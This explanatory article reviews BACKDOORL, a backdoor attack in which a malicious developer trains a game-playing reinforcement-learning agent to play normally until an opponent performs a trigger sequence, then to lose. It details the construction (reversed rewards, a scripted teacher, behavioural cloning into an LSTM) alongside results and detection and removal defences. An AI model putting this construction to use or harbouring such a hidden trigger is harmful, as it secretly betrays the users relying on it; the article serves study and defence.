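# BACKDOORL: a backdoor in game-playing agents that an opponent's behaviour sets off

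## How the backdoor is built

BACKDOORL is an attack on software agents that learn two-player games by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more numerical reward. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021), a paper at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, showed how a malicious developer can train an agent that plays normally until its opponent performs a chosen sequence of actions, and then plays to lose. The opponent's movements are enough to set off the backdoor, without any tampering with the agent or its sensors during the game. The games were simulated contests between two robot bodies, such as sumo wrestling and a race to opposite finish lines, which Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) designed for *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*.

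### Two-player games and backdoors

The usual mathematical model of such a contest is a two-player Markov game. It has a set of states, each describing the whole situation at one moment, and a set of actions for each player. At every time step both players act, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The game is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and the two actions. Each player also receives a reward from its own reward function. In the sumo game of Bansal and colleagues, for instance, the winner gets +1000 and the loser −1000.

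A player's policy is the rule, here a neural network, by which it chooses its next action from what it observes. Training looks for a policy that maximises the discounted sum of rewards:

Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), over time steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here s is a state, a is the player's action, and R is the player's reward. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

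Training is harder with two players because the best action for one depends on what the other does, and the other may be learning too. Fixing one player's policy removes this difficulty. The fixed player draws its action in a given state from the same probabilities every time, so the learner can treat it as part of the environment's randomness. Formally, including the fixed policy in the transition and reward functions leaves an ordinary one-player problem that standard algorithms can handle.

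A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model during training and that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, switches it on. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, a study of self-driving cars, defined it by two conditions. Write M for the honest model, M′ for the tampered one and y for the output the attacker wants:

- on inputs with the trigger, P(‖M′ − y‖ > ε) < δ
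- on all other inputs, P(‖M′ − M‖ > ε′) < δ′

The tolerances ε, ε′, δ and δ′ are all small, so the tampered model almost always does roughly what the attacker wants when the trigger is present, and roughly what the honest model would do without it. The second condition makes a backdoor hard to find, because a user who tests the model without the trigger will see ordinary behaviour.

### Triggers before BACKDOORL

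Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, planted backdoors in agents that play Atari video games and observe the game as screen images. The trigger was a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the upper left corner. During training they stamped the patch on a small share of the frames, in one case 20,000 out of 80 million, and changed the rewards on those frames to +1 if the agent took the action the attacker wanted and −1 otherwise. The agent learned that this action earned a reward whenever the patch was present.

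To use such a backdoor, the attacker has to stamp the patch on the screen again and keep it there while the agent is playing. In Breakout, Kiourti and colleagues stamped every frame from a random starting point onwards. One of their backdoored agents lost a life after 24 frames on average, compared with 723 for an untampered agent under the same treatment. No move in Breakout lets a player paint nine pixels in the corner of the screen, so the attacker must be able to edit the agent's input directly.

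That power is easy to assume in an emulator but hard to get in a world that several parties share. Wang and colleagues give the example of a driver, who can change what another car's camera films by pulling in front of it but cannot make a landmark disappear. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) raises a related problem for real robots. They combine several kinds of sensor data, and an attacker may be able to alter some of the inputs but not others.

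*Stop-and-Go* came closer to using behaviour as a trigger. Its agent controls a self-driving car and observes the positions and speeds of vehicles on the road. The trigger is a particular combination of those positions and speeds, which an attacker can create by driving an ordinary car, without editing any sensor readings. In what the paper calls an insurance attack, the attacker's car brakes hard in front of the self-driving car, and the backdoored controller accelerates the self-driving car into it.

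Wang and colleagues play down this precedent because the controller "does not interact with the vehicles". This seems too harsh, since a car that rams the attacker's car has interacted with it. Two other differences are more convincing. The triggers in *Stop-and-Go* rest on established equations of traffic flow, and an attacker has no comparable equations for wrestling robots. Also, once the conditions that trigger the insurance attack are met, they hold until the crash, because the gap between the cars only shrinks. The controller therefore doesn't need to remember the trigger, whereas in BACKDOORL the trigger can end long before the game does.

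Later papers have turned this difference into categories. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks through an opponent's actions from attacks through perturbed observations, while *BehaviorGuard* (2026) separates "instant" triggers, such as a pixel patch, from "sequential" ones that unfold over several steps. *Plan2Cleanse* also treats a patch as a trigger of length one, which is mathematically valid but obscures the practical question of who can produce the trigger.

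An opponent's behaviour can also defeat an agent that nobody has tampered with. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took trained agents from the games of Bansal and colleagues, held their policies fixed, and trained opponents against them. In a game where a runner has to get past a blocker, the trained blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions. It won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the blocker had been winning through what the runner observed and not by getting in its way.

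To build a backdoor, the attacker picks the trigger and the response in advance and trains the agent to connect them. An adversarial policy instead exploits a flaw that ordinary training left behind, so the attacker has to search for the flaw, with no guarantee of what will turn up. The two attacks could look the same to a spectator, because in both the opponent does something odd and a competent agent starts to fail.

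### Step 1: a policy that loses quickly

In BACKDOORL's threat model, the attacker is a developer who trains the agent for a user or offers it for download. The attacker can do anything during training, but afterwards can act only through the opponent's moves. The user can examine the agent's program and recognise suspicious structure, but cannot find a backdoor hidden in a neural network's parameters.

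BACKDOORL assumes that the attacker fully controls the agent's training. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) object in *Fox in the Henhouse* that this is still a great deal of control, because BACKDOORL makes the backdoor easier to set off but no easier to plant. The objection is correct, and how such an agent might reach a user is a separate problem.

The developer first needs a policy that loses quickly. Standing still is not always the fastest way to lose. In the race between four-legged "ants", a motionless ant blocks the opponent, which then spends many steps getting around it, so the ant would lose faster if it first stepped aside. Working out by hand how best to lose each game takes time and expertise, so Wang and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead.

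They took the method of Gleave and colleagues and turned it round. Where the original fixes the victim and trains an opponent to win, BACKDOORL fixes a normal opponent and trains an agent to lose. The agent maximises

Σ γᵗ · (c − R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁))

The minus sign in front of R reverses the game's rewards, so the agent is rewarded for losing. The constant c is a small negative number that penalizes the agent for every step the game continues.

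To illustrate the effect, compare a loss at step 54 with a loss at step 110, roughly the average times that Wang and colleagues measured for a fast-failing and a motionless humanoid in the race game. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.995, the reward for a loss is −1000, the fine is c = −1, and all other rewards are zero. The discount factor and the reward for a loss come from Bansal and colleagues, while the fine is invented for this example.

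| | Loss at step 54 | Loss at step 110 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prize for losing, 1000 × γᵗ | 763 | 576 |
| Fines, steps 0 to t | −48 | −85 |
| Total | 715 | 491 |

The early loss scores higher, so training pushes the policy towards it. The discount accounts for most of the 224-point gap, and the fine for only 37 points. This is why *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) can restate the objective without c and still describe a policy that fails fast. The fine strengthens the push towards an early loss. With c = −10, the totals would be 281 and −277, a gap of 558.

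Reversing the reward has a side effect that Wang and colleagues do not discuss. Under the original rules of the race and the sumo game, both players lose 1000 points for a draw, the same penalty as for a loss. Reversing the sign makes a draw and a loss equally rewarding. If the experiments kept those rewards, training did not favour losing over drawing quickly. In their sumo game, a player who falls before the two have touched produces a tie. "Fast-failing" is therefore best read as ending the game quickly without winning, which matters for the results, where ties are common.

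### Step 2: a scripted agent that switches sides

The developer now has two policies: π_fail, the fast-failing one, and π_win, a normal policy that plays to win. The simplest way to combine them is a script:

- if the trigger has occurred, play π_fail(s)
- otherwise, play π_win(s)

This agent behaves exactly as the attacker wants, but the attacker could not ship it. The program contains a flag, a true-or-false variable that records whether the trigger has occurred, and an explicit branch that switches to a second policy if it has. Anyone who found this branch in a sumo player's code would recognise the backdoor, and under the threat model the user can check for it. The developer therefore keeps the script and uses it as a teacher for the network that the user will eventually receive.

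### Step 3: recorded games without the flag

The teacher needs an opponent that sometimes gives the trigger, so Wang and colleagues scripted that player as well. With a set probability p, it plays the whole trigger sequence and then goes back to playing to win. Otherwise, it plays a normal game.

Taken literally, the paper's formula gives the trigger probability p of starting at every step when it is not already running, so even a small p can put a trigger in many games. If p were 0.01, about 45% of games lasting 60 steps would contain one (1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45). The resulting share of triggered games, called the poisoning rate, is what matters for training. A higher rate teaches the losing response more firmly but makes the attack less stealthy.

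During these games the scripted agent does not have to recognise the trigger at all. It reads the opponent's flag directly. (The published formula clears that flag as soon as the trigger sequence ends. The scripted agent therefore needs its own lasting note that a trigger has occurred, or it would go back to playing to win halfway through its defeat.)

The developer then records the games as sequences of states and actions, leaving out the flag. Some recordings show a normal game. In the others, the opponent performs the trigger and the agent starts to lose, with the opponent's movements as the only reason visible in the recording.

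Leaving out the flag is essential because no opponent in a real match will send the agent a signal that the trigger has occurred, and a network that relied on one would never switch. Without the flag, the network has to recognise the trigger from its effect on what the agent observes.

### Step 4: one network that copies the script

The last step is behavioural cloning, which is supervised training on the recordings. A single network, π, learns to reproduce the action that the scripted agent took at each recorded step, by minimising

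Σ ℓ(π(sₜ), aₜ), over all steps of all recorded games

where ℓ measures the distance between the network's action and the recorded one, for example the squared difference. Rewards play no part any more. What the user receives is one network with no branch and no flag in its code, and the choice between winning and losing is spread over its parameters.

In the recordings, the same posture of the two bodies may appear both in a normal game, where the correct action is one that helps to win, and just after a trigger, where it is one that helps to lose. A network given only the current observation could not distinguish these cases. The output that minimises its squared-error loss would be an average of the two actions, which is good for neither winning nor losing. The network therefore needs to use earlier observations too.

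Wang and colleagues therefore used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of neural network that carries information from earlier steps to later ones. At each step an LSTM updates its internal memory m roughly as follows:

mₜ = fₜ · mₜ₋₁ + iₜ · (new content)

The forget gate f and the input gate i take values between 0 and 1, and the network learns when to open and close them. To store that a trigger has occurred, the network has to open the input gate when the trigger occurs and keep the forget gate near 1 afterwards.

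Memory is useful even for recognising the trigger, which in the main experiments was the opponent staying still. The agents of Bansal and colleagues observe the opponent's position and joint angles but not the speed of its joints, so an opponent that is standing still may look the same in a single observation as one in mid-stride. The agent has to compare observations over several steps to tell the difference.

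Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, had already shown that an LSTM agent can keep acting on a trigger after it disappears. Their agent crossed a grid to the user's destination while avoiding holes. If a coloured patch appeared in its field of view for a single step, it headed for the attacker's destination from then on. They trained this behaviour by reinforcement learning rather than cloning, using rewards that changed once the patch had appeared.

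The researchers also looked inside the network and found that the values of a few memory cells jumped when the patch appeared and stayed at the new level for a long time. They did not find this pattern in a clean agent. When they changed the values of such cells by hand, the agent changed its destination but still avoided the holes as well as before. This is good evidence that a handful of cells controlled whether the backdoor was active, at least in that small network.

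A switch in memory can also flip by accident. On an empty 23 × 23 grid, larger than those it was trained on, the backdoored agent of Yang and colleagues walked to the attacker's destination without encountering any patch. The memory cells that held the switch had drifted out of their normal range somewhere between steps 23 and 30. This is a problem for an attacker because a user might notice the agent misbehaving without the trigger.

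### Why the trigger, the memory and the speed of failure depend on one another

The attacker wants a short trigger, because an opponent that behaves strangely for a long time attracts attention. But once the trigger ends, only the network's memory keeps the losing behaviour going. According to Wang and colleagues, this memory fades gradually and lasts hundreds of steps at most. The agent has to finish losing before then, so the construction begins with a policy that fails fast.

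As an invented example, suppose that the forget gate of the relevant cell settles at 0.98. After 54 steps the cell still holds 34% of the value that the trigger left in it, and after 110 steps it holds 11%. An agent that lost by standing still would have to act on a trace about a third as strong. An attacker who kept the trigger going for the whole game, as Kiourti and colleagues kept their patch on the screen, would not need the network to remember the trigger or lose quickly. But an opponent that stands still throughout is conspicuous, and in a race it never reaches its own finish line.

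The backdoor may depend less on the LSTM than this reasoning implies. Once an agent has begun to topple, its posture already differs from those in normal play, so a network without memory might also learn to complete the fall. Wang and colleagues did not train a memoryless network for comparison.

The nearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who planted behavioural triggers in Atari agents through the rewards that the agents earned against a manipulative training partner. In the game Boxing, with one standard training algorithm, the trigger worked 91.3% of the time on LSTM agents and 35.0% on agents with a convolutional network, which has no memory beyond its input. In Pong the figures were 48.0% and 34.4%. Both kinds of network received the last ten frames at once and the trigger lasted four steps, so the whole trigger could fit in the convolutional network's input. Liu and colleagues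 attribute the gap to the LSTM's ability to connect a response with a later reward. Cloning involves no rewards, so the comparison only loosely supports BACKDOORL's use of an LSTM.

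## What the attack did in four simulated games

Wang and colleagues tested BACKDOORL in four games that Bansal and colleagues had built in a physics simulator. Each player is either a four-legged "ant" with 8 motorised joints or a humanoid with 17.

- Run to Goal (ants) and Run to Goal (humanoids): the players start face to face, and each runs for a finish line on the other's side. The first to arrive wins. If neither arrives, the game is a tie.
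- You Shall Not Pass (humanoids): a runner tries to reach a line behind a blocker. The blocker wins if the runner fails, so ties are impossible.
- Sumo (humanoids): a player wins if it has touched the other and is still standing after the other has fallen. If a player falls before any contact, the game is a tie.

The main trigger was an opponent that stood still for some steps and then went back to playing to win. In three of the games, the opponent stood still at the start. In Sumo, it began standing still after about 60 steps, because the match would only be a tie if the agent collapsed before the players had touched.

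Wang and colleagues played 1,000 games per condition and repeated the training three times to see how much the learning curves varied. With 1,000 games, chance can move a win rate near 50% by about 3 percentage points either way, so smaller differences mean little.

### How fast the fast-failing policy fails

Before building the full agent, they checked that a policy trained to lose really does lose sooner than a passive agent that takes no action. These are the average numbers of steps until each failed against a normal opponent:

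| Game | Fast-failing policy | Passive agent | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 223.5 | 265.8 | 16% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 53.6 | 109.9 | 51% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 63.0 | 71.7 | 12% |
| Sumo | 40.2 | 60.9 | 34% |

The reduction in steps is large in the humanoid race but only nine steps in You Shall Not Pass. The ant race is the hardest test of the network's memory, because the trigger comes at the very start and even an ant that is trying to lose needs 223 steps to do so.

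Wang and colleagues sampled 500 games played by backdoored agents and found that most lasted 60 to 70 steps, with a general range of 40 to 100. These figures can't apply to the ant race if losing it takes more than 200 steps on average.

Guo and colleagues provide better support for the fast-failing policy. They built variants of the attack in which the trigger made the agent stand still or move at random. These agents failed in at most 39.4% of games with ants and 75.9% with humanoids, rates they describe as lower than those for agents with a fast-failing policy.

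### Wins, ties and losses

The main experiment compared a backdoored agent with and without the trigger, and added a baseline of two normal agents playing each other. Each cell gives wins / ties / losses, in per cent:

| Game | Backdoored, with trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Normal agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 23.8 / 2.4 / 73.8 | 49.9 / 5.1 / 45.0 | 51.0 / 3.0 / 46.0 |
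| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 9.9 / 69.3 / 20.8 | 47.1 / 0.7 / 52.2 | 47.4 / 1.4 / 51.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.0 / 0.0 / 83.0 | 49.9 / 0.0 / 50.1 | 49.5 / 0.0 / 50.5 |
| Sumo | 10.9 / 54.7 / 34.4 | 28.1 / 42.2 / 29.7 | 35.5 / 34.4 / 30.1 |

Wang and colleagues report in the abstract that the winning rate fell by 17% to 37%, meaning percentage points. The figures are the same in the preprint and the conference proceedings. Relative to what the agent won without the trigger, it lost between 52% of its wins (in the ant race) and 79% (in the humanoid race), so the abstract's figures, if anything, understate the effect on winning.

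The paper also states that losses rise by 4% to 33%. This is true of three games, but in the humanoid race losses fell from 52.2% to 20.8%. Wins fell there too, and ties rose from 0.7% to 69.3%, so the trigger usually kept the backdoored agent from winning without making its opponent win.

The attack works as sabotage if the agent stops winning. But an attacker who wants to win the race would do better not to use the trigger, since the opponent won 52.2% of games without it and 20.8% with it. Under Bansal and colleagues' rewards of +1000 for a win and −1000 for any other result, using the trigger would lower the opponent's average score from +44 to −584.

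Wang and colleagues do not explain the ties. The reversed reward probably contributed, because it may have given the fast-failing policy no incentive to get out of the opponent's way.

The same problem was milder in Sumo. The trigger raised losses by only 4.7 points, while ties rose by 12.5 points despite the 60-step delay meant to prevent them.

The middle column tests stealth by showing what a user would see in ordinary play. In three games, the backdoored agent's win rate was within about a point of the normal agent's. In Sumo it won 28.1% of games against the normal agent's 35.5%, a gap too large to attribute to chance over 1,000 games. It lost about as often as the normal agent but tied more. A user who had a good normal agent to compare it with could notice that it won a fifth fewer games, although that alone wouldn't point to a backdoor. Some of the gap may also come from ordinary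 variation between training runs, which the table can't show because it gives a single figure per condition.

### Longer triggers, other triggers and more poisoned games

Wang and colleagues then varied the length of the standstill. The cells below give the backdoored agent's wins / losses in per cent, and the remaining games were ties:

| Trigger length (steps) | Run to Goal (ants) | Run to Goal (humanoids) | You Shall Not Pass | Sumo |
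| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 40.9 / 56.1 | 11.2 / 4.0 | 27.8 / 72.2 | 15.9 / 2.8 |
| 10 | 31.7 / 65.2 | 14.9 / 0.5 | 19.9 / 80.1 | 8.7 / 4.5 |
| 30 | 16.5 / 78.3 | 0.0 / 14.5 | 0.0 / 100 | 10.0 / 32.1 |
| 50 | 17.4 / 78.0 | 0.0 / 5.0 | 0.0 / 100 | 9.1 / 35.2 |
| 100 | 5.0 / 94.3 | 0.0 / 9.4 | 0.0 / 100 | 8.7 / 36.8 |

BACKDOORL reports that a longer trigger generally gives a higher "win rate", which makes sense only if this means the opponent's win rate. On that reading, the claim fits the results for You Shall Not Pass and mostly fits those for the ant race, where the rate is flat between 30 and 50 steps. It does not fit the humanoid race, where the opponent's win rate varies between 0.5% and 14.5% with no clear trend.

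In Sumo, once the trigger reaches 10 steps, its length hardly affects how often the backdoored agent wins. It does affect whether the other games end in ties or losses, which winning rates alone don't show. More than 80% of games were ties after a short trigger, while about a third were losses from 30 steps onwards.

Wang and colleagues do not give the trigger length behind their main results. Guo and colleagues, who rebuilt the attack, say the default is 25 steps. That fits three of the games, where the main winning rate lies between the rates for 10 and 30 steps. But in the humanoid race, the main result was 69.3% ties, while all five trigger lengths tested produced at least 84%. The two experiments must therefore have differed in some other way, perhaps only in the training run.

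BACKDOORL also tested two triggers other than standing still. In one the opponent shifted to the left, and in the other it kept its left arm bent, which only humanoids can do. When the opponent shifted, the backdoored agent won 22.9% of games in the ant race, 2.9% in the humanoid race, 21.8% in You Shall Not Pass and 6.0% in Sumo. When the opponent bent its arm, the agent won 4.0%, 0.0% and 3.7% of games in the three humanoid games, in the same order. So the attack does not depend on a conspicuous pause. However, at least 74% of games in the humanoid race and 85% in Sumo still ended without a winner.

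The last variable was the poisoning rate, which they tested only in the ant race:

| Poisoning rate | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wins | 44.2% | 40.7% | 32.6% | 26.0% |
| Losses | 52.5% | 57.8% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| Ties | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% |

The backdoor grows steadily stronger as the proportion of poisoned games rises. Wang and colleagues add that a higher poisoning rate also makes it less stealthy. That is plausible, but testing it would require the winning rate without the trigger at each poisoning rate, which they do not report.

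At a poisoning rate of 10%, the agent's winning rate was only about 6 percentage points below the 49.9% of the untriggered agent in the main experiment. With the trigger, the agent in the main experiment won 23.8% of its games, which is lower than any winning rate in this table. That agent was therefore probably trained on a fairly high share of poisoned games, at least 40%, or tested with a longer trigger.

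### The missing control

The normal agents in the main experiment only played each other and never saw the trigger. An opponent that stands still changes the game for any agent, backdoored or not, so some of the drop in the winning rate could come from the pause rather than the backdoor.

The missing control is a normal agent facing the same trigger. If that agent still won about half of its games, the backdoor would explain the whole drop in win rate. If it also began to lose or tie, the backdoor would explain only the difference between the two agents' results.

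In the races, the pause would probably help a normal agent by giving it a head start, although a motionless ant is also an obstacle. In Sumo, the pause's effect on the number of ties is hard to guess.

As a baseline for their adversarial policies, Gleave and colleagues put normal agents against a lifeless opponent that exerted no force. It won less than 1% of games in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass, so in those games a normal agent does not lose merely because the other player does nothing.

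They did not run this test in Run to Goal. They also changed the rules of Sumo so that a player who falls before any contact loses, whereas Wang and colleagues would count that as a tie. So we can't tell from their result whether the extra Sumo ties come from the backdoor.

The backdoored agent won none of its 1,000 games of You Shall Not Pass against an opponent with a bent arm. This is also good indirect evidence, because a bent arm gives neither player a head start and doesn't block the way, so it's hard to see what besides the backdoor could have caused the losses.

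Chen and colleagues reported a direct version of the control in 2026, after rebuilding the attack for the humanoid race. When the opponent performed triggers, normal agents won 47.0% of games and backdoored agents won 34.7%. The 47.0% nearly matches the win rate of normal humanoids without any trigger in 2021, which suggests that the triggers did little to a normal agent. But these triggers were bent limbs and randomly sampled movements, so the control for standing still is missing.

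Even a perfect version of this control could not show whether the backdoored agent had learned to lose only when it sees the trigger or whenever its opponent does something unusual. Testing this requires playing the backdoored agent against an opponent that behaves unusually without performing the trigger.

In Sumo, Guo and colleagues found that their backdoored wrestlers often failed against movements that were not the trigger, including those of an untrained opponent. They suspect that the wrestlers had overfitted to normal opponents. If the 2021 agent had the same weakness, its Sumo backdoor was much less specific than intended, and a clumsy opponent could set it off by accident.

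### How strong the attack was when others rebuilt it

Two groups published rebuilt versions in 2026 as targets for their defences. These are the backdoored agents' winning rates with no defence in place, first without the trigger and then with it:

| Game | Wang and colleagues | *BehaviorGuard* | Chen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% → 23.8% | 49.9% → 18.8% | |
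| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% → 9.9% | | 34.7% with trigger |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% → 17.0% | 48.7% → 18.3% | |
| Sumo | 28.1% → 10.9% | 33.0% → 15.9% | |

The winning rates of the agents in *BehaviorGuard* fell by 31, 30 and 17 points, close to the original drops of 26, 33 and 17 in 2021. This is fairly strong evidence that the effect on winning is real and that other people can reproduce it. But *BehaviorGuard* leaves out the humanoid race, the only game where the original attack reduced the opponent's wins. For the other games, it gives winning rates without separating ties from losses.

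The version by Chen and colleagues is much weaker. Their backdoored humanoids still won about a third of their games under attack, compared with a tenth for those of Wang and colleagues. One reason may be the low poisoning rate. Chen and colleagues mixed 500 poisoned games with 2,000 normal ones, a rate of 20%, and at that rate the ants of Wang and colleagues also kept most of their wins. The randomly sampled triggers may also have been harder to learn.

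Guo and colleagues tried to extend the attack to a fifth game, Sumo with ants, and failed. In dozens of experiments, the backdoored ant mostly stood still, and the games ran long and ended in ties. When asked, the BACKDOORL team told them that an ant is too stable. A humanoid can lose at Sumo by falling over on its own, but a four-legged ant stays up until its opponent pushes it.

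## Tests of detection and removal

A user who suspects a backdoor can retrain the agent, search for the trigger before deploying it, or watch for odd behaviour during play. Retraining changes the network's parameters, so the user needs a copy of them. Searching requires only a simulator to run the agent in. To monitor play, the user must be able to observe the agent's actions and have a record of its normal behaviour.

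### Retraining on normal games

Wang and colleagues tested only fine-tuning. They recorded 1,000 games without the trigger, trained their backdoored agents for 200 epochs (passes through the recordings), and then played the agents against an opponent that performed the trigger. In 2026, *BehaviorGuard* retrained its own backdoored agents by reinforcement learning and also measured the effect on ordinary play. These are the winning rates before and after:

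| Game | 2021, with trigger | 2026, with trigger | 2026, no trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 23.8% → 39.0% | 18.8% → 37.4% | 49.9% → 48.9% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 9.9% → 5.0% | | |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.0% → 23.8% | 18.3% → 27.7% | 48.7% → 37.3% |
| Sumo | 10.9% → 22.5% | 15.9% → 27.8% | 33.0% → 27.2% |

In 2021, fine-tuning raised the winning rate by 6.8 to 15.2 percentage points in three games and lowered it by 4.9 points in the humanoid race. Wang and colleagues suspect that overfitting caused the drop. Another 500 epochs changed the rates by about a point at most.

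Wang and colleagues argue that the losing behaviour stays in place because normal games seldom contain the trigger. Training on such games can strengthen the winning behaviour, but it gives the network almost no examples of what to do after a trigger. This fits the lack of progress over the extra 500 epochs. Wang and colleagues did not report how the fine-tuned agents played without the trigger, so some of the gain may come from generally better play.

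Retraining can also do harm. In the 2026 results for You Shall Not Pass, the retrained agent gained 9.4 points against opponents that used the trigger but lost 11.4 points against those that did not. On those figures, retraining improves the agent's overall results only if more than about 55% of its opponents use the trigger.

An obvious improvement is to include games that contain the trigger and the correct response to it, but the user first has to find the trigger.

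### Searching with a trained opponent

Guo and colleagues published PolicyCleanse, the first search method for this attack, in 2022 and presented it at a computer-vision conference in 2023. PolicyCleanse trains an opponent to make the suspicious agent fail. The defender must be able to run the agent in the game and see its rewards, but does not need its parameters to detect a backdoor.

1. The defender freezes the agent's policy and picks a random seed, a number that fixes the starting conditions of the game.
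2. In the acting phase, the searching opponent moves for 10 steps against a humanoid or 40 against an ant. At each step it earns the agent's reward with the sign reversed.
3. In the observing phase, the opponent stands still for 50 steps. If the humanoid falls, or the ant's total reward over these steps is abnormally low, the opponent earns a bonus. Otherwise it pays a penalty.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the opponent's policy, and the cycle repeats.
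5. The defender trains further opponents in the same way, each with a different seed.

With N acting steps, the opponent maximises

Σ γᵗ · (−R(t)) + γᴺ · B, over steps t = 0 to N − 1

where R is the agent's reward and B is the bonus or penalty. The observing phase is necessary because a backdoored agent takes time to fail. Guo and colleagues found that its rewards separated clearly from a normal agent's only after about 40 steps. Detection improved as they lengthened the observing phase, up to 50 steps.

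For ants, Guo and colleagues defined "abnormally low" by running the agent 500 times against a motionless opponent and setting the threshold roughly four standard deviations from the typical result. This could fail against BACKDOORL's main trigger, which was standing still, because the reference runs would contain the trigger and the ant's losing behaviour would count as typical. The test did not expose this problem because each backdoored agent had a different, randomly chosen trigger.

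That test used 50 backdoored and 50 normal agents for each game and type of body. The trigger detection success rate is the share of seeds for which the search found actions that made the agent fail. After 2,000 training iterations, it was at least 11.6% for backdoored ants, at least 36.6% for backdoored humanoids, and zero for normal agents. Guo and colleagues report 100% accuracy in classifying the agents.

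The two results are compatible because one success is enough to condemn an agent. If each seed succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of K seeds succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 0.116, this probability is 92% for 20 seeds and 99.9% for 60. In practice, a single seed identified about 80% of backdoored agents in three of the games, and three seeds identified all of them. The 11.6% is therefore a lower bound for the hardest cases, which include variants of the attack without a fast-failing policy.

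The same arithmetic makes the method very sensitive to false alarms. If a search on a normal agent wrongly succeeded for one seed in a thousand, running 500 seeds would flag 39% of normal agents as backdoored. The absence of false alarms among 50 normal agents is encouraging, but it is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 6% of agents.

The search finds actions that make the agent fail, which may differ from the attacker's trigger. Guo and colleagues therefore call them "pseudo triggers", though in several games they looked similar to the real trigger. Finding a pseudo trigger is enough to detect a backdoor, and also to remove it if the agent responds to the pseudo trigger and the real one in the same way.

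To remove the backdoor, PolicyCleanse takes the games in which a pseudo trigger made the agent fail and replaces the agent's actions with ones that earn more reward. It then trains the agent by behavioural cloning on a mix of these corrected games and normal ones. The corrected games provide the examples that plain fine-tuning lacks, but the defender now needs the agent's parameters. With the same amount of data, the method beat the fine-tuning of 2021 by at least 3 percentage points in every game. The ants got worse, however, once the number of pseudo triggers passed 1,000.

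Guo and colleagues concede that PolicyCleanse is sensitive to attackers who adapt to it, but they argue that adapting would make the backdoor weaker and less stealthy.

### Searching with a tree

Chen and colleagues also looked for opponent actions that make the agent fail, but without training an opponent. Their method, Plan2Cleanse, uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning technique used in programs that play Go. Each branch of the tree is a possible sequence of opponent actions, and a simulator shows what happens along it. The defender needs the simulator and must be able to run the agent, but doesn't need the agent's parameters or clean training data.

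At each point in the tree, the search either tries a completely random action or samples near the best action so far. "Near" means closer to that action than to any other action already tried there. The search then simulates the result and updates its estimate of how much damage the action can do:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the opponent actions already tried in s′. A damaging sequence raises the score of every action leading to it, so the search explores those actions more. Finally, the defender replays the best sequences to check that they reliably make the agent fail.

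Chen and colleagues tested the method on ten backdoored agents of each kind, with 500 seeds and at most 1,000 games per seed. Besides the two races, they used a simulated radio network in which an agent assigns phones to base stations and sets transmission power. An attacker controls one phone, and a sequence of its signals is the trigger. The researchers divided these agents by how readily the trigger activated them. The table gives the trigger detection success rates:

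| Search method | Humanoids | Ants | Radio, easily activated | Radio, moderately | Radio, rarely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random actions | 0.030 | 0.586 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| PolicyCleanse | 0.609 | 0.595 | 0.949 | 0.484 | 0.121 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.997 | 0.946 | 0.936 | 0.906 | 0.735 |

Plan2Cleanse was clearly better in four of the five settings. It was also faster, needing an average of 46 simulated steps to find a trigger for a humanoid, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. The limit of 1,000 games put PolicyCleanse at a disadvantage, since it originally used 3,000 games to reach a success rate of about 80% on humanoids.

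The gap matters less when a tester can try several seeds to decide whether an agent has a backdoor. At a success rate of 0.609 per seed, five independent seeds would all miss a backdoored humanoid about 1% of the time. Plan2Cleanse's advantage matters most for the radio agents that rarely responded to their trigger, because PolicyCleanse would need many more seeds to detect them.

On ants, PolicyCleanse's trained opponent did no better than one moving at random, a comparison missing from the method's original evaluation. Chen and colleagues suggest that an ant's limited range of movement gives random actions a fair chance of setting off the backdoor. But random actions are very unlikely to reproduce one particular sequence across eight joints. The backdoored ants probably respond to a much wider range of movements than the attacker chose, which makes them easier to detect.

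Chen and colleagues also checked for false alarms by running the search on normal agents, and found no triggers. The "Normal" baseline in their results scores zero everywhere, but it is a backdoored agent that never encounters its trigger, so it doesn't show how the search performs on normal agents.

Plan2Cleanse leaves the backdoor in the network and intervenes during play. When the opponent's action resembles one from a known trigger, it simulates several variations on the agent's intended action and plays the one with the best predicted result. Under attack, humanoids won 53.3% of games with Plan2Cleanse, compared with 39.7% after PolicyCleanse's retraining. Ants did better with PolicyCleanse, winning 40.3% of games compared with 31.3% with Plan2Cleanse.

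The humanoid result is suspiciously good, because a normal humanoid facing the same triggers won only 47.0%. Chen and colleagues think replanning both removes the backdoor's effects and stabilises the agent's movements. A simpler explanation is that looking ahead in a simulator makes any agent play better. Testing a normal agent with the same replanning would separate this general improvement from the removal of the backdoor's effects, but they did not report that test.

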